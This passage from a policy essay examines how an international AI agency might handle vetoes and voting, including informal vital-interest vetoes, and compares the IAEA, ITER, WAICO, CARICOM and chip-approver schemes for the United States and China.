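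Other articles of the draft reduce what a guilty state could gain from its veto. The United States and China would each run their own verification, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it learned. Any party with credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence could take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. The Council would review such an attack for compliance with the treaty, but the draft does not require its permission beforehand. A state that vetoed an inspection could still be attacked by the rival whose inspectors it had kept out. If the attacker sat on the Council, it could presumably veto a finding that its attack violated the treaty.

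The proposal's argument for a small Council is that no agreement would work without both AI powers, and that fewer members can change the rules faster. The Council could admit other states, but under the consensus rule each new member would also gain a veto. Amendments would take effect for all parties once the Council agreed, and states outside it could only make recommendations. The proposal's proponents conceded in 2025 that the political will for such a treaty did not exist.

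### Who signs the rules for AI chips

*Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of three reports on tamper-resistant controls for AI chips, considers a veto that the hardware would enforce. An extra processor on each chip would allow only work that complied with a set of rules. Changing the rules would require a software update digitally signed by every "approver". The approvers would probably be major states or groups of states, and the manufacturer would install their keys when assembling the chip. If one of them refused to sign, chips would reject the new rules. The other approvers could not override that refusal with a vote, whereas the vital-interest veto lasted only while other governments held back from voting.

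The drawback is that the rules could be no stricter than the most risk-tolerant approver would accept. Adding approvers would protect more states from abuse but slow the system further.

Under the scheme, each update would expire after a set time, perhaps three months, and a chip without a newer one would lock. A state that had secretly learned to bypass the controls on its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign new updates. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, could extend the existing rules. Changing the rules would still require unanimity.

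The right number of signatures for an extension is hard to choose. If one were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If an extension needed two of three approvers, any two could threaten a shutdown to extract concessions from the third. The report also considers accepting the shutdown, on the view that AI development should continue only with the consent of everyone it might endanger.

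The main alternative is a supermajority, in which an update needs *k* of *n* votes. A state can block an update alone if it holds more than *n* − *k* votes. (Aarne and Petrie say "at least", which is one vote too few. If an update needs 67 of 100 votes and one state holds 33, the other 67 votes can still pass it.) A major state without that share would risk other states voting together to slow down the chips or models it relied on, or to make it share its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to bargain for enough votes to block updates alone, which would in effect make them approvers.

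They acknowledge that states might accept less because a supermajority can restrain a state that has become too powerful. A government might welcome that if it did not know whether it would be the one restrained. The United States and China can have little doubt that they would be, since a rule aimed at the leading developers would be aimed at them.

The report also contains a simple model of when a state would keep to an agreement, and it helps show why votes matter. Let *C* be the value of cooperating, *W* the value of winning an AI race, *d* the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and *p* the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins. Cooperation is worthwhile as long as

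*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < *C*

With *C* = 1, *W* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1, a state should cooperate if *p* is below 0.74. Setting *C* at 1 assumes what Aarne and Petrie call "a very equal agreement". If a state expects the others to outvote it and so values membership at only 0.8, the threshold falls to 0.59, and breaking the agreement becomes attractive at lower odds of winning. A veto could raise *C* for that state, but it would lower *C* for the others if it let a cheating state escape inspection. All these values are guesses, and the model treats losing the race as no better than catastrophe.

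The prediction about bargaining is based on incentives, not on actual negotiations. Older organisations provide some evidence of whether powerful states behave this way.

### Weighted votes in existing organisations

Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) surveys possible models for an international AI project. It is a self-described rough note that relies heavily on conversations with language models, so its details are less reliable than the broad pattern it describes. States join most readily where they have a veto, but organisations with vetoes are slow to decide anything. Majority voting is quicker, but states that expect to be outvoted are less willing to accept it. Weighted votes attract powerful states at the expense of weak ones.

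The International Monetary Fund weights votes mainly by the size of each economy. Amendments and changes to members' shares need 85 per cent of the votes, and only the United States has enough to block them alone.

Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network, gave the United States even more voting power. Under its first rules, major decisions needed American support plus another 12.5 per cent of the votes, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5 per cent after sixty days, and the Americans could get that share without any European votes. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions for sixty days but not prevent them. The Five had understood the "reasonable time" of 1966 in much the same way, though it had no fixed length.

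From 1973 Intelsat capped the American share of votes at 40 per cent. Its board could then make important decisions with either two thirds of the weighted votes or the support of all but three members. The United States could block the first route alone but needed three allies to block the second.

ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, is the closest precedent for the United States and China, since both are members. The European Union has 45.6 per cent of the votes, and the other six members have 9.1 per cent each. But decisions on the budget, amendments, new members and the choice of Director-General must be unanimous. The United States and China accepted small voting shares in an organisation where each had a formal veto on the most important questions.

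The International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, protects groups of states rather than single states. Its Council has 36 members in separate chambers, including one of four large consumers of the minerals, one of four large investors and one of four exporters. A substantive decision needs two thirds of the Council and fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it, so three states in a chamber of four can block it. Distributing the profits, however, requires unanimity.

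The Clinton administration signed the revised terms of 1994, which reserved a Council seat for the United States, but the Senate never approved them. Forethought's explanation that the United States stayed out because it did not get weighted voting is therefore too simple. A voting rule that satisfies American negotiators may still not satisfy the Senate, where a treaty needs two thirds of the votes.

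Weighting votes by computing capacity would suit the United States better than China. Suppose an AI agency gave out 100 votes this way, and the United States had 70, China 15 and everyone else 15. With a two-thirds threshold, the United States could pass any decision alone, and China would have no veto. Even at the International Monetary Fund's 85 per cent threshold, China would be one vote short of a veto. The agency would have to require at least 86 votes, or unanimity, to give China the veto it already has in ITER.

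| Body and decision | Rule | Could the United States block it alone? | Could China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft superintelligence agreement, Council decisions | consensus | yes | yes |
| Chip rules, basic version | every approver signs | yes, as an approver | yes, as an approver |
| International Monetary Fund, amendments | 85% of weighted votes | yes | no |
| ITER, budget and amendments | unanimity | yes | yes |
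| Seabed Authority Council, substantive decisions | two thirds, with no chamber opposed | not a member | no |
| IAEA Board, most decisions | majority | no | no |

### Agencies without a national veto

The IAEA is the main exception to the pattern, because the United States and China are both members and neither has a veto. Its Board has 35 members, including 13 that hold seats as countries with advanced nuclear technology, and approves the budget by a two-thirds majority. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with China voting against. The Board cannot punish a breach itself, but it can report one to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any response.

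OpenAI had this agency in mind in May 2026, when its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support an international AI body led by the United States, with China as a member. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), he suggested forming it by linking the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation with AI safety institutes in other countries. The report mentions no voting rule. American leadership could mean a permanent chair, extra votes or only that the United States would initiate the body's creation, and China's response might well depend on which. If the body copied the IAEA's Board, a majority could outvote either country.

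China has gone further and founded an organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It grew out of a 2023 Chinese initiative that stressed national sovereignty, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. After more states joined, SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* listed 37 members, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia but not the United States. According to a Chinese government briefing cited in Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026), China had ratified the agreement by November.

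WAICO's members first seek consensus. If they fail "after every effort has been exhausted", two thirds of those present and voting can decide, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. His account mentions no veto for China. If all 38 founding states ratified and voted, a decision would need 26 of them, and China would need twelve allies to block it. (Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision among the original 29. The quorum would be 20, so the minimum is 14, unless some of those present abstained.)

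China, an AI power, has thus formally accepted that other states can outvote it on AI, contrary to what Aarne and Petrie's argument would suggest. But it gave up little. WAICO's listed functions are civilian cooperation, training and the coordination of standards, and they include neither inspections nor limits on what members may build. Its headquarters are in Shanghai, and SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities, which makes a coalition against the host unlikely. Members can also leave at a year's notice. Western powers similarly accepted equal votes in GATT, the post-war trade agreement, because it was mainly a forum for negotiation and easy to leave. China's membership of WAICO is therefore weak evidence of how it would vote on a treaty that let foreigners inspect its data centres.

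None of these AI proposals lets a state block a majority by declaring a vital interest, and none relies on an unwritten understanding about when to vote. The closest wording is in the withdrawal clause of the draft superintelligence agreement, which lets a state leave if it decides that extraordinary events "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country", a phrase common in arms control treaties. As with the Luxembourg Compromise, the state judges its own interest. But the clause only lets the state leave, and the state must first give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Its former partners could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence.

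### Where governments stood in late 2026

American officials had indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI. But before President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, they said they would explore a channel for regular talks with China on the subject, as Claims Journal reports. After another summit in September, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

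Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while the Chinese account said that AI should remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders wanted humans to be involved in every military decision made with AI. Neither government put that in a written statement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

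Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. Six states, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits, so it leaves the signatories little to vote on.

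On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on all countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). He had said at WAICO's launch that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern the technology, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His position is hard to reconcile with a council of two countries. The United States and China each have a veto in their bilateral dialogue, because nothing happens unless both agree. They would have to negotiate for a veto in a global body.

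## Could an informal vital-interest veto bring the AI powers in?

The United States and China could demand a formal veto in the founding treaty of a global AI agency, like the one each has in the ITER fusion project. Other governments might refuse, or their parliaments might not ratify such a treaty. An alternative could be modelled on the settlement of January 1966. The treaty would let the agency's board decide by majority, but the members would separately declare that whenever a state considered a very important interest at stake, they would look for a solution acceptable to all before anyone called a vote. Existing proposals for an AI agency contain no such understanding, so the arguments for and against it are inferences from the European record and a few other organisations, except where a named author makes them.

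### The case for an unwritten veto

An informal understanding like that of 1966 would let every member ratify the treaty on equal terms. Brazil would have the same vote as China and the same right to declare a vital interest. By contrast, the UN Charter names five permanent members of the Security Council, each with a veto, and the draft superintelligence agreement would begin with a council of two. A government that signs a text like that has to explain to its parliament why other countries rank above its own.

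The objector would also have to bargain. A government with a formal veto can refuse and wait, as Orbán did over the loan to Ukraine. A government that relies on its partners' restraint does not know how long they will hold back, so it has a reason to say what it would accept. In 1993 France threatened to block the farm-trade deal with the United States, then settled for a different schedule of cuts. An American government that disliked a reporting rule might likewise accept it if technical details stayed confidential.

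An unwritten veto can also fade. A state with a formal veto can normally block its abolition, which is why EU members still need unanimity to move foreign policy subjects to majority voting. The vital-interest veto, by contrast, lost its force without a treaty amendment abolishing it. If the AI powers came to trust the agency, their informal veto could lapse in the same way, without either having to renounce it publicly.

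With an informal veto, members could leave open whether any of them actually had one. Chinese negotiators could tell Beijing that China had a veto, and Dutch ministers could tell their parliament that it did not, much as France and the other five member states lived with opposite readings of the Luxembourg Compromise after 1966. A written clause would force governments to have that argument while founding the agency, when they trusted one another least.

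### France was already a member

In January 1966 France had belonged to the Community for eight years and wanted farm money that only its partners could provide. The Luxembourg Compromise let it return to an arrangement it already valued. A leading AI state outside a new agency would have no such arrangement to return to, and the agency would offer it mainly restrictions.

A treaty is also harder to ratify if the veto is only an unwritten promise. The text would allow other countries to outvote the United States, and the president could only assure senators that this would not happen. Howe gave British MPs a similar assurance in 1986, but he could point to twenty years of practice, which a new agency would not have.

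Each AI power might want reliable knowledge of what the other is building as much as France wanted farm money. Neither can send inspectors into the other's data centres without an agreement. But the prospect of such knowledge attracts only a government that fears its rival's AI more than it dislikes limits on its own, and it would be just as attractive in a bilateral treaty with a formal veto for each side.

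A state that has not yet joined has one advantage over France, since it can insist on the understanding before it signs. Walker argued in 1982 that Britain, Denmark and Greece had joined the Community knowing that the veto was part of its procedures. If he was right, an established custom can influence a decision to join. An agency could therefore start with voluntary standards, let its members get used to not outvoting one another on declared vital interests, and only then ask the AI powers to accept binding limits. But the European custom took years to form, and AI developers might not wait that long.

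### Consensus first at the atomic agency

Both AI powers already belong to an agency with a similar custom, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and neither has a veto on its Board. In *Steering the Atoms for Peace and Development*, Fyhr (2024), a Finnish diplomat at the UN organisations in Vienna, explains that a majority of those present and voting can take most decisions, but members usually try for consensus, a practice diplomats call the "Vienna Spirit". The budget legally needs a two-thirds majority, yet by custom the Board does not vote on it. Fyhr writes that such precedents have no clear legal status but have a lot of influence in practice. VCDNP (2024), a research centre in Vienna, describes the same practice in the General Conference, where all the agency's members seek consensus first and decide most questions by simple majority if they fail.

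This is much closer to the Five's reading of 1966 than to the French one. The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* do not require governors to reach consensus. Any governor can move to close a debate at any time. Two governors may speak against the motion, and the Board then votes on it immediately, so a simple majority decides when a reasonable time has run out. A governor can also move to postpone a decision to a fixed date. Britain obtained a postponement from the fisheries ministers in 1978, but it needed only a cooperative chair, whereas a governor needs a majority of the Board.

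Fyhr writes that members have increasingly challenged the Vienna Spirit in recent years, and that the Board votes more often. China has lost at least five of these votes, all on Iran's nuclear programme. The Board censured Iran by 20 to 2 in June 2024 (FDD, *IAEA Members Vote to Censure Iran Over Nuclear Violations*, 2024) and by 19 to 3 that November (Erlanger, *U.N. Watchdog Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program Secrecy*, 2024). In June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its obligations by the same margin. A year later it voted 21 to 3 to demand a full account of Iran's enriched uranium (ExchangeMonitor, *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution ordering Iran disclosure*, 2026). On 9 September 2026 it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council.

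China has stayed in the agency throughout, so an AI power can tolerate losing votes on a security question, but these votes concerned Iran's facilities, not China's. Fyhr notes that the nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which include both AI powers, have only "voluntary offer" agreements with the agency, which let them choose which sites to open to inspectors. An AI agency would have to inspect the AI powers before anyone else, because they lead in the technology it would regulate.

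China is also protected by its veto in the UN Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action there unlikely because China and Russia, which also has a veto, opposed the referral. China can therefore accept losing a vote in Vienna. If an AI agency also had to rely on the Security Council to punish a breach, both AI powers would be protected by their existing vetoes without any new understanding, and the agency could never punish either of them.

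### A promise that others can withdraw

In May 1982, Britain's partners stopped honouring its unwritten veto at a single meeting. An AI power would have to consider the same risk before accepting limits on a technology it regards as central to its security. The hormones judgment suggests that it could not rely on a court to enforce an informal veto either.

A pact between the two AI powers would not remove the risk of being outvoted. Suppose a board has fifteen member states and ten votes carry a decision. The two powers promise never to vote against each other's declared vital interests. If one objected and the other kept its promise, the remaining thirteen states could still carry the decision. To block it, the objecting power would need at least four of them to withhold their votes too.

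Those governments might hold back anyway, to avoid losing a member they need. A dispute at the IAEA tested this in September 1982, four months after the British defeat. Arab and other developing countries rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation to the General Conference, winning the crucial vote by a margin of one. The decision had little practical effect, since the conference had an hour left and Israel remained a member, but the United States walked out and stopped its payments. A United Nations record from that autumn says the United States was curtailing its presence while it reassessed its participation.

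By February the United States was negotiating its return to the IAEA, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US tries to get back into UN's anti-A-bomb agency*. It owed $14.5 million, and Congress had made $10 million available on condition that the Board certified Israel's right to participate fully. An American official said that any further action against Israel would make it very hard for the United States to stay. At the next General Conference, the American delegate supported a Nordic motion against a new Iranian challenge to Israel's credentials, according to an IAEA record.

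The United States had no veto, but the other members now knew that another such vote might lose them American support. Its influence came from its money and its research laboratories, which supplied much of the technology for inspections. An AI power would have similar influence in an AI agency, whatever the members had promised. The informal veto would add a period of talks before anyone walked out, which the American case lacked. Critics told The Christian Science Monitor that the walkout had backfired, and a long absence would have forced the agency to cut back inspections that the United States wanted.

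The promise can be useful without being enforceable, but it has to satisfy governments before they join, and the events of 1982 count against it. Only a state worried that it could not leave would need the promise, and that state would not trust it.

### When every rule touches security

Agriculture ministers claimed vital interests over fish, grain and farm prices, and Britain's attempt to block a farm price vote in 1982 failed largely because its real grievance was the budget. Requiring a claimed interest to be relevant to the measure under vote would exclude few claims in an AI agency, because most measures could affect national security. A training limit affects military systems, a reporting rule reveals how much computing power a country has, and even a common safety test might expose weaknesses that an enemy could exploit.

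Governments have tended to want firmer protection than custom provides when security is at stake. Forethought cites a study by Blake and Payton of about 300 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. The study found that organisations dealing with security were more likely to require unanimity.

There is also no neutral way to separate technical questions from political ones. In 1982 American officials said they had left the IAEA meeting to keep politics out of the agency. In September 2026 the United States backed the referral of Iran, while China, Russia and Iran complained of "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter", as the Arms Control Association reports.

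Reciprocity would restrain use of the veto more than it did in Europe. If the United States kept its training runs out of the agency's reports for reasons of national security, China would claim the same exemption, and the United States would lose the information it had joined to obtain. Germany faced no comparable penalty when it claimed a vital interest over grain in 1985. But this restraint would work only for rules that each AI power wants the other to obey. It wouldn't protect rules that both would rather avoid, such as a lower cap on the largest training runs, and those may be the rules that other countries need most.

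The treaty could also exclude purely military systems from the agency's powers. This would prevent some vital-interest claims, but not many, because the same model can write software for a bank and for an air force.

### Decisions that cannot wait

While ministers argued about the price of wheat, the old price usually stayed in force, and farmers could live with it. Delay would be a bigger problem for an agency that suspected an illegal training run. If the run took three months and the members talked for four, the inspectors would arrive after it had finished.

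Aarne and Petrie's model of an AI race shows how such a delay could undermine an agreement. They suggest that *p*, the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins the race, stays near 0.5 if the others detect the violation quickly, and rises if the violator can build up a lead first. With their values for the other terms, keeping the agreement is worth 1, while breaking it is worth 0.675 when *p* is 0.5 and 1.08 when *p* is 0.8. A veto that kept inspectors out long enough to raise *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 would therefore give a state reason to break an agreement that both sides would otherwise have kept. The numbers are illustrative, but any delay in detection makes cheating more attractive.

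The obvious remedy is to let states claim a vital interest only when the agency makes a rule, not when it applies one. Cheysson drew this distinction in 1982, when he said the Compromise must not cover measures that carry out an agreed policy. A state could oppose an inspection rule for as long as the understanding allowed, but would have to admit the inspectors once the rule was in force.

This protects the agency but makes the offer less attractive. A government that fears spies in its data centres worries about the inspections themselves. It might accept the distinction if the rule limited what inspectors could see, and it would then put all its bargaining effort into that rule.

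### Small states would have the same right

If every member had a veto, a small state that hosted a secret data centre for someone else could use it too. An AI power that preferred not to claim a vital interest itself could ask a friendly government to do so. Even without such arrangements, members could come to use the veto more widely. European ministers began with vital interests and went on to block minor matters, partly because those who let a colleague block a decision expected the same favour in return.

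Limiting the right to the United States and China would solve this, but the treaty would lose the advantage of having no privileged states. An informal veto may not need that limit. It depends on the other members choosing not to outvote a state that objects, and they have more reason to do so for a state whose departure would cripple the agency than for one they could do without. The veto would therefore favour powerful states in practice, even though the treaty treated all members equally.

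The European evidence for this is thin. The best-documented successes belonged to France, Britain and Germany, but Britain succeeded in 1978 and failed in 1982, although its size had not changed. Small states would also notice the inequality, and some might prefer an open privilege for large states that they could limit in writing. Aarne and Petrie suggest a different way to include small states in the control of AI chips, by letting a bloc of them act together as one approver. The bloc's shared veto would be more reliable than each state's informal one.

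### The Caribbean clause

The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) has a written rule that the members, not the claimant, judge whether a vital interest is at stake. The rule is *Article 29* of the treaty that established CARICOM's single market. Ministers normally decide by a qualified majority of at least three quarters of the members. If two thirds of the members determine that an issue is critical to one member's "national well-being", the decision requires unanimity. Abstentions do not prevent unanimity as long as three quarters of the members vote in favour.

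Searchlight (2026), a newspaper in St Vincent, reports that there are fifteen full members and puts three quarters of them at twelve; two thirds is ten.

| Question before the ministers | Votes needed out of 15 | Partners the objecting state needs |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt an ordinary decision | 12 | 3, to block it |
| Declare the issue critical to a member | 10 | 9, to obtain the declaration |
| Adopt a decision on a critical issue | 12, with none against | none, to block it |

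The clause therefore offers an objector very little. An objector with three partners can block an ordinary decision by denying it a twelfth vote. With nine partners, the objector can obtain a declaration that lets it block the decision alone. A government with nine partners would rarely need the declaration, unless those partners thought its interest was genuine but still wanted to vote for the measure, in which case they would be giving it the power to defeat something they supported.

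No recorded use of the clause is easy to find. The arithmetic may explain why, or ministers may have settled difficult cases before anyone asked for a declaration. Caribbean governments also have other ways to protect themselves. The heads of government decide unanimously in their Conference, where each has a formal veto unless it abstains. With the Conference's agreement, a state can opt out of a decision if this does not harm the Community's fundamental objectives. The treaty also gives the Caribbean Court of Justice (2020) exclusive jurisdiction to issue advisory opinions on how to interpret it, and the court has issued one on opting out of rules on the free movement of workers.

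Single states have still held up the Community's plans. Trinidad and Tobago Newsday's *PM* quotes Keith Rowley, then Trinidad and Tobago's prime minister, as saying that one territory's negative vote had been delaying the single market. He did not name the territory, and the article does not mention which voting rule applied. He proposed letting willing members go ahead. In 2022 the heads of government adopted a protocol that lets three or more members seek closer cooperation with the support of two thirds, according to The Voice's *CARICOM Heads Approve Enhanced Cooperation Protocol* (2022). An AI agency would gain less from such a protocol, because the states most likely to stay out are those whose AI it most needs to control.

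### What the members would have to settle

The founders of an agency could copy the four paragraphs of 1966 and leave everything else to practice, or they could specify some of the terms. Each term they specified would make the understanding more predictable and harder to let lapse.

They would first have to decide who judges a claim. If the claimant does, it can veto almost any rule. If the other members do, as in the Caribbean, an AI power gains little from the understanding, because the states that want to outvote it also decide whether its claim is valid. An independent panel would be fairer, but a government might have to show it military secrets to prove its case. The most workable choice is probably to let the claimant judge its own interest, but to limit the effect of a claim to a delay and a serious search for a compromise, after which the board would vote.

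A duty to explain a vital-interest claim would help and would place little burden on the state making it. Britain proposed in 1985 that a state should explain its claim before the foreign ministers. An AI agency could ask for a written statement of which interest the rule threatened and what change would remove the threat. The second part matters more because it gives the other states something to negotiate about. Sensitive details could go in a confidential annex.

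Fixed time limits would avoid the old quarrel over how long a reasonable delay is. Intelsat's founders gave the Europeans sixty days to hold up a budget or a launch, and an AI agency could set a different period for each kind of decision, perhaps ninety days for a new reporting rule and a week for an urgent change to a safety standard. Members would also have to decide what happens when the time runs out. Under the EU's social security brake, a draft lapses after four months if the heads of government do nothing. If the agency put the draft to a vote instead, a member could not defeat it by delay alone.

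Referral to leaders makes sense where leaders meet regularly, as EU leaders do. The American and Chinese presidents met several times in 2026, but they may not do so every year. If they settled a disputed rule between themselves, the other members would have to accept the result or reopen a bargain that both AI powers supported. Referral would probably work better as an option within the time limit than as a separate stage after it.

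Members should not be able to claim a vital interest to block inspections under existing rules, findings of breach or the renewal of last year's budget. The Caribbean treaty offers a useful precedent, since it bars a state that is party to a dispute or faces sanctions from voting on the matter in the Conference. Another safeguard would be to let the agency's director take temporary measures while the members talk, as the Commission did with its grain price cut of 1985.

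Limits on what a majority may do can also protect states. Aarne and Petrie discuss a "baseline ruleset", a set of basic permissions that AI chips would return to if their current rules expired. A state that rejected new rules could fall back on this baseline, which would always allow small-scale computing. They think this would make majority voting easier to accept, but that major states would still not tolerate indefinite exclusion from advanced AI research. They also consider allowing the rules to change only by becoming more permissive. That would reassure a state worried about future majorities, but it would stop the agency from responding to new dangers.

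The members could put these terms in the board's rules of procedure, which are easier to change than a treaty and more definite than a gentleman's agreement. But Fyhr doubts that the IAEA Board's rules are legally binding, and two thirds of the Board can amend them. An AI power would notice that a majority large enough to outvote it might also be large enough to abolish its protection.

### One reporting rule under five procedures

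Suppose an AI agency has a board of fifteen states with one vote each, and a decision needs ten votes. Six states can therefore block a decision by voting against it or abstaining. The board considers a rule requiring every developer to report training runs above 10^25 operations before starting them. One AI power objects that the reports would reveal military projects. The other fourteen states, including its rival, support the rule.

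Under the French reading of 1966, the members keep talking until all fifteen agree. The other fourteen might offer to exempt military runs or let the agency keep the reports secret. If the AI power rejects every offer, there is no rule and developers report nothing.

Under the Five's reading, the same talks take place, but the chair can call a vote after a reasonable time. The rule passes by 14 to 1 and binds the AI power, which must then comply, disobey or leave. To block the rule, the AI power would have to persuade five of the other fourteen to withhold their votes.

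The Ioannina rule does not help a state that stands alone. The 1995 version required opponents to have 88 per cent of a blocking minority. On this board that rounds up to six states, which is already enough to block a measure outright. The current EU formula requires 55 per cent, or four states, so the AI power would need three partners just to obtain more talks. Without them, the board could vote the same day.

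An emergency brake modelled on the EU's foreign policy clause would let the AI power stop the vote by giving its reasons. Ten other members could refer the matter to the heads of government, where the AI power's own leader could refuse consent. Under the criminal-law version, nine or more of the fourteen could adopt the rule for themselves. Their developers would then report their training runs, but the AI power's developers would not, because it would not have joined.

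Under the Caribbean rule, the AI power asks the board to declare the matter critical to its national well-being. It needs ten votes and has one, so nine of the states that want the proposed rule would have to help an opponent defeat it. If they refuse, the board adopts the proposed rule by 14 to 1.

| Procedure | Partners needed for a delay | Partners needed to stop the rule | Result if the AI power stands alone |
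|---|---|---|---|
| French reading | 0 | 0 | no rule |
| Five's reading | 0 | 5 | adopted after a reasonable time |
| Ioannina rule, current formula | 3 | 5 | adopted at once |
| Emergency brake | 0 | 0 | no rule, or a rule for the other fourteen only |
| Caribbean rule | no separate right to a delay | 5 by ordinary vote, or 9 for a veto | adopted at once |

A government deciding whether to join would probably first consider what would happen if no other state supported it. Only the French reading and the emergency brake would protect it in that case. The brake is written down, so a president can show it to the Senate. The Five never accepted the French reading, and other states would have little reason to accept it from the start in an AI agency. If they did, they might as well write it into the treaty.

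The Five's reading could still be enough for an AI power that expected to find five partners when it mattered. The IAEA Board's votes on Iran suggest that this is more realistic than China's defeats there imply. The IAEA Board ignores abstentions when it counts a majority, whereas the imagined board would need ten votes out of fifteen, so an abstention would count against a proposal. The same two-thirds requirement on the 35-member IAEA Board would be 24 votes, and none of the five resolutions that China opposed received more than 23. With the same votes, China would have blocked all five without claiming a vital interest, though some of the governments that abstained might have voted in favour if their abstention had been enough to defeat the resolution.
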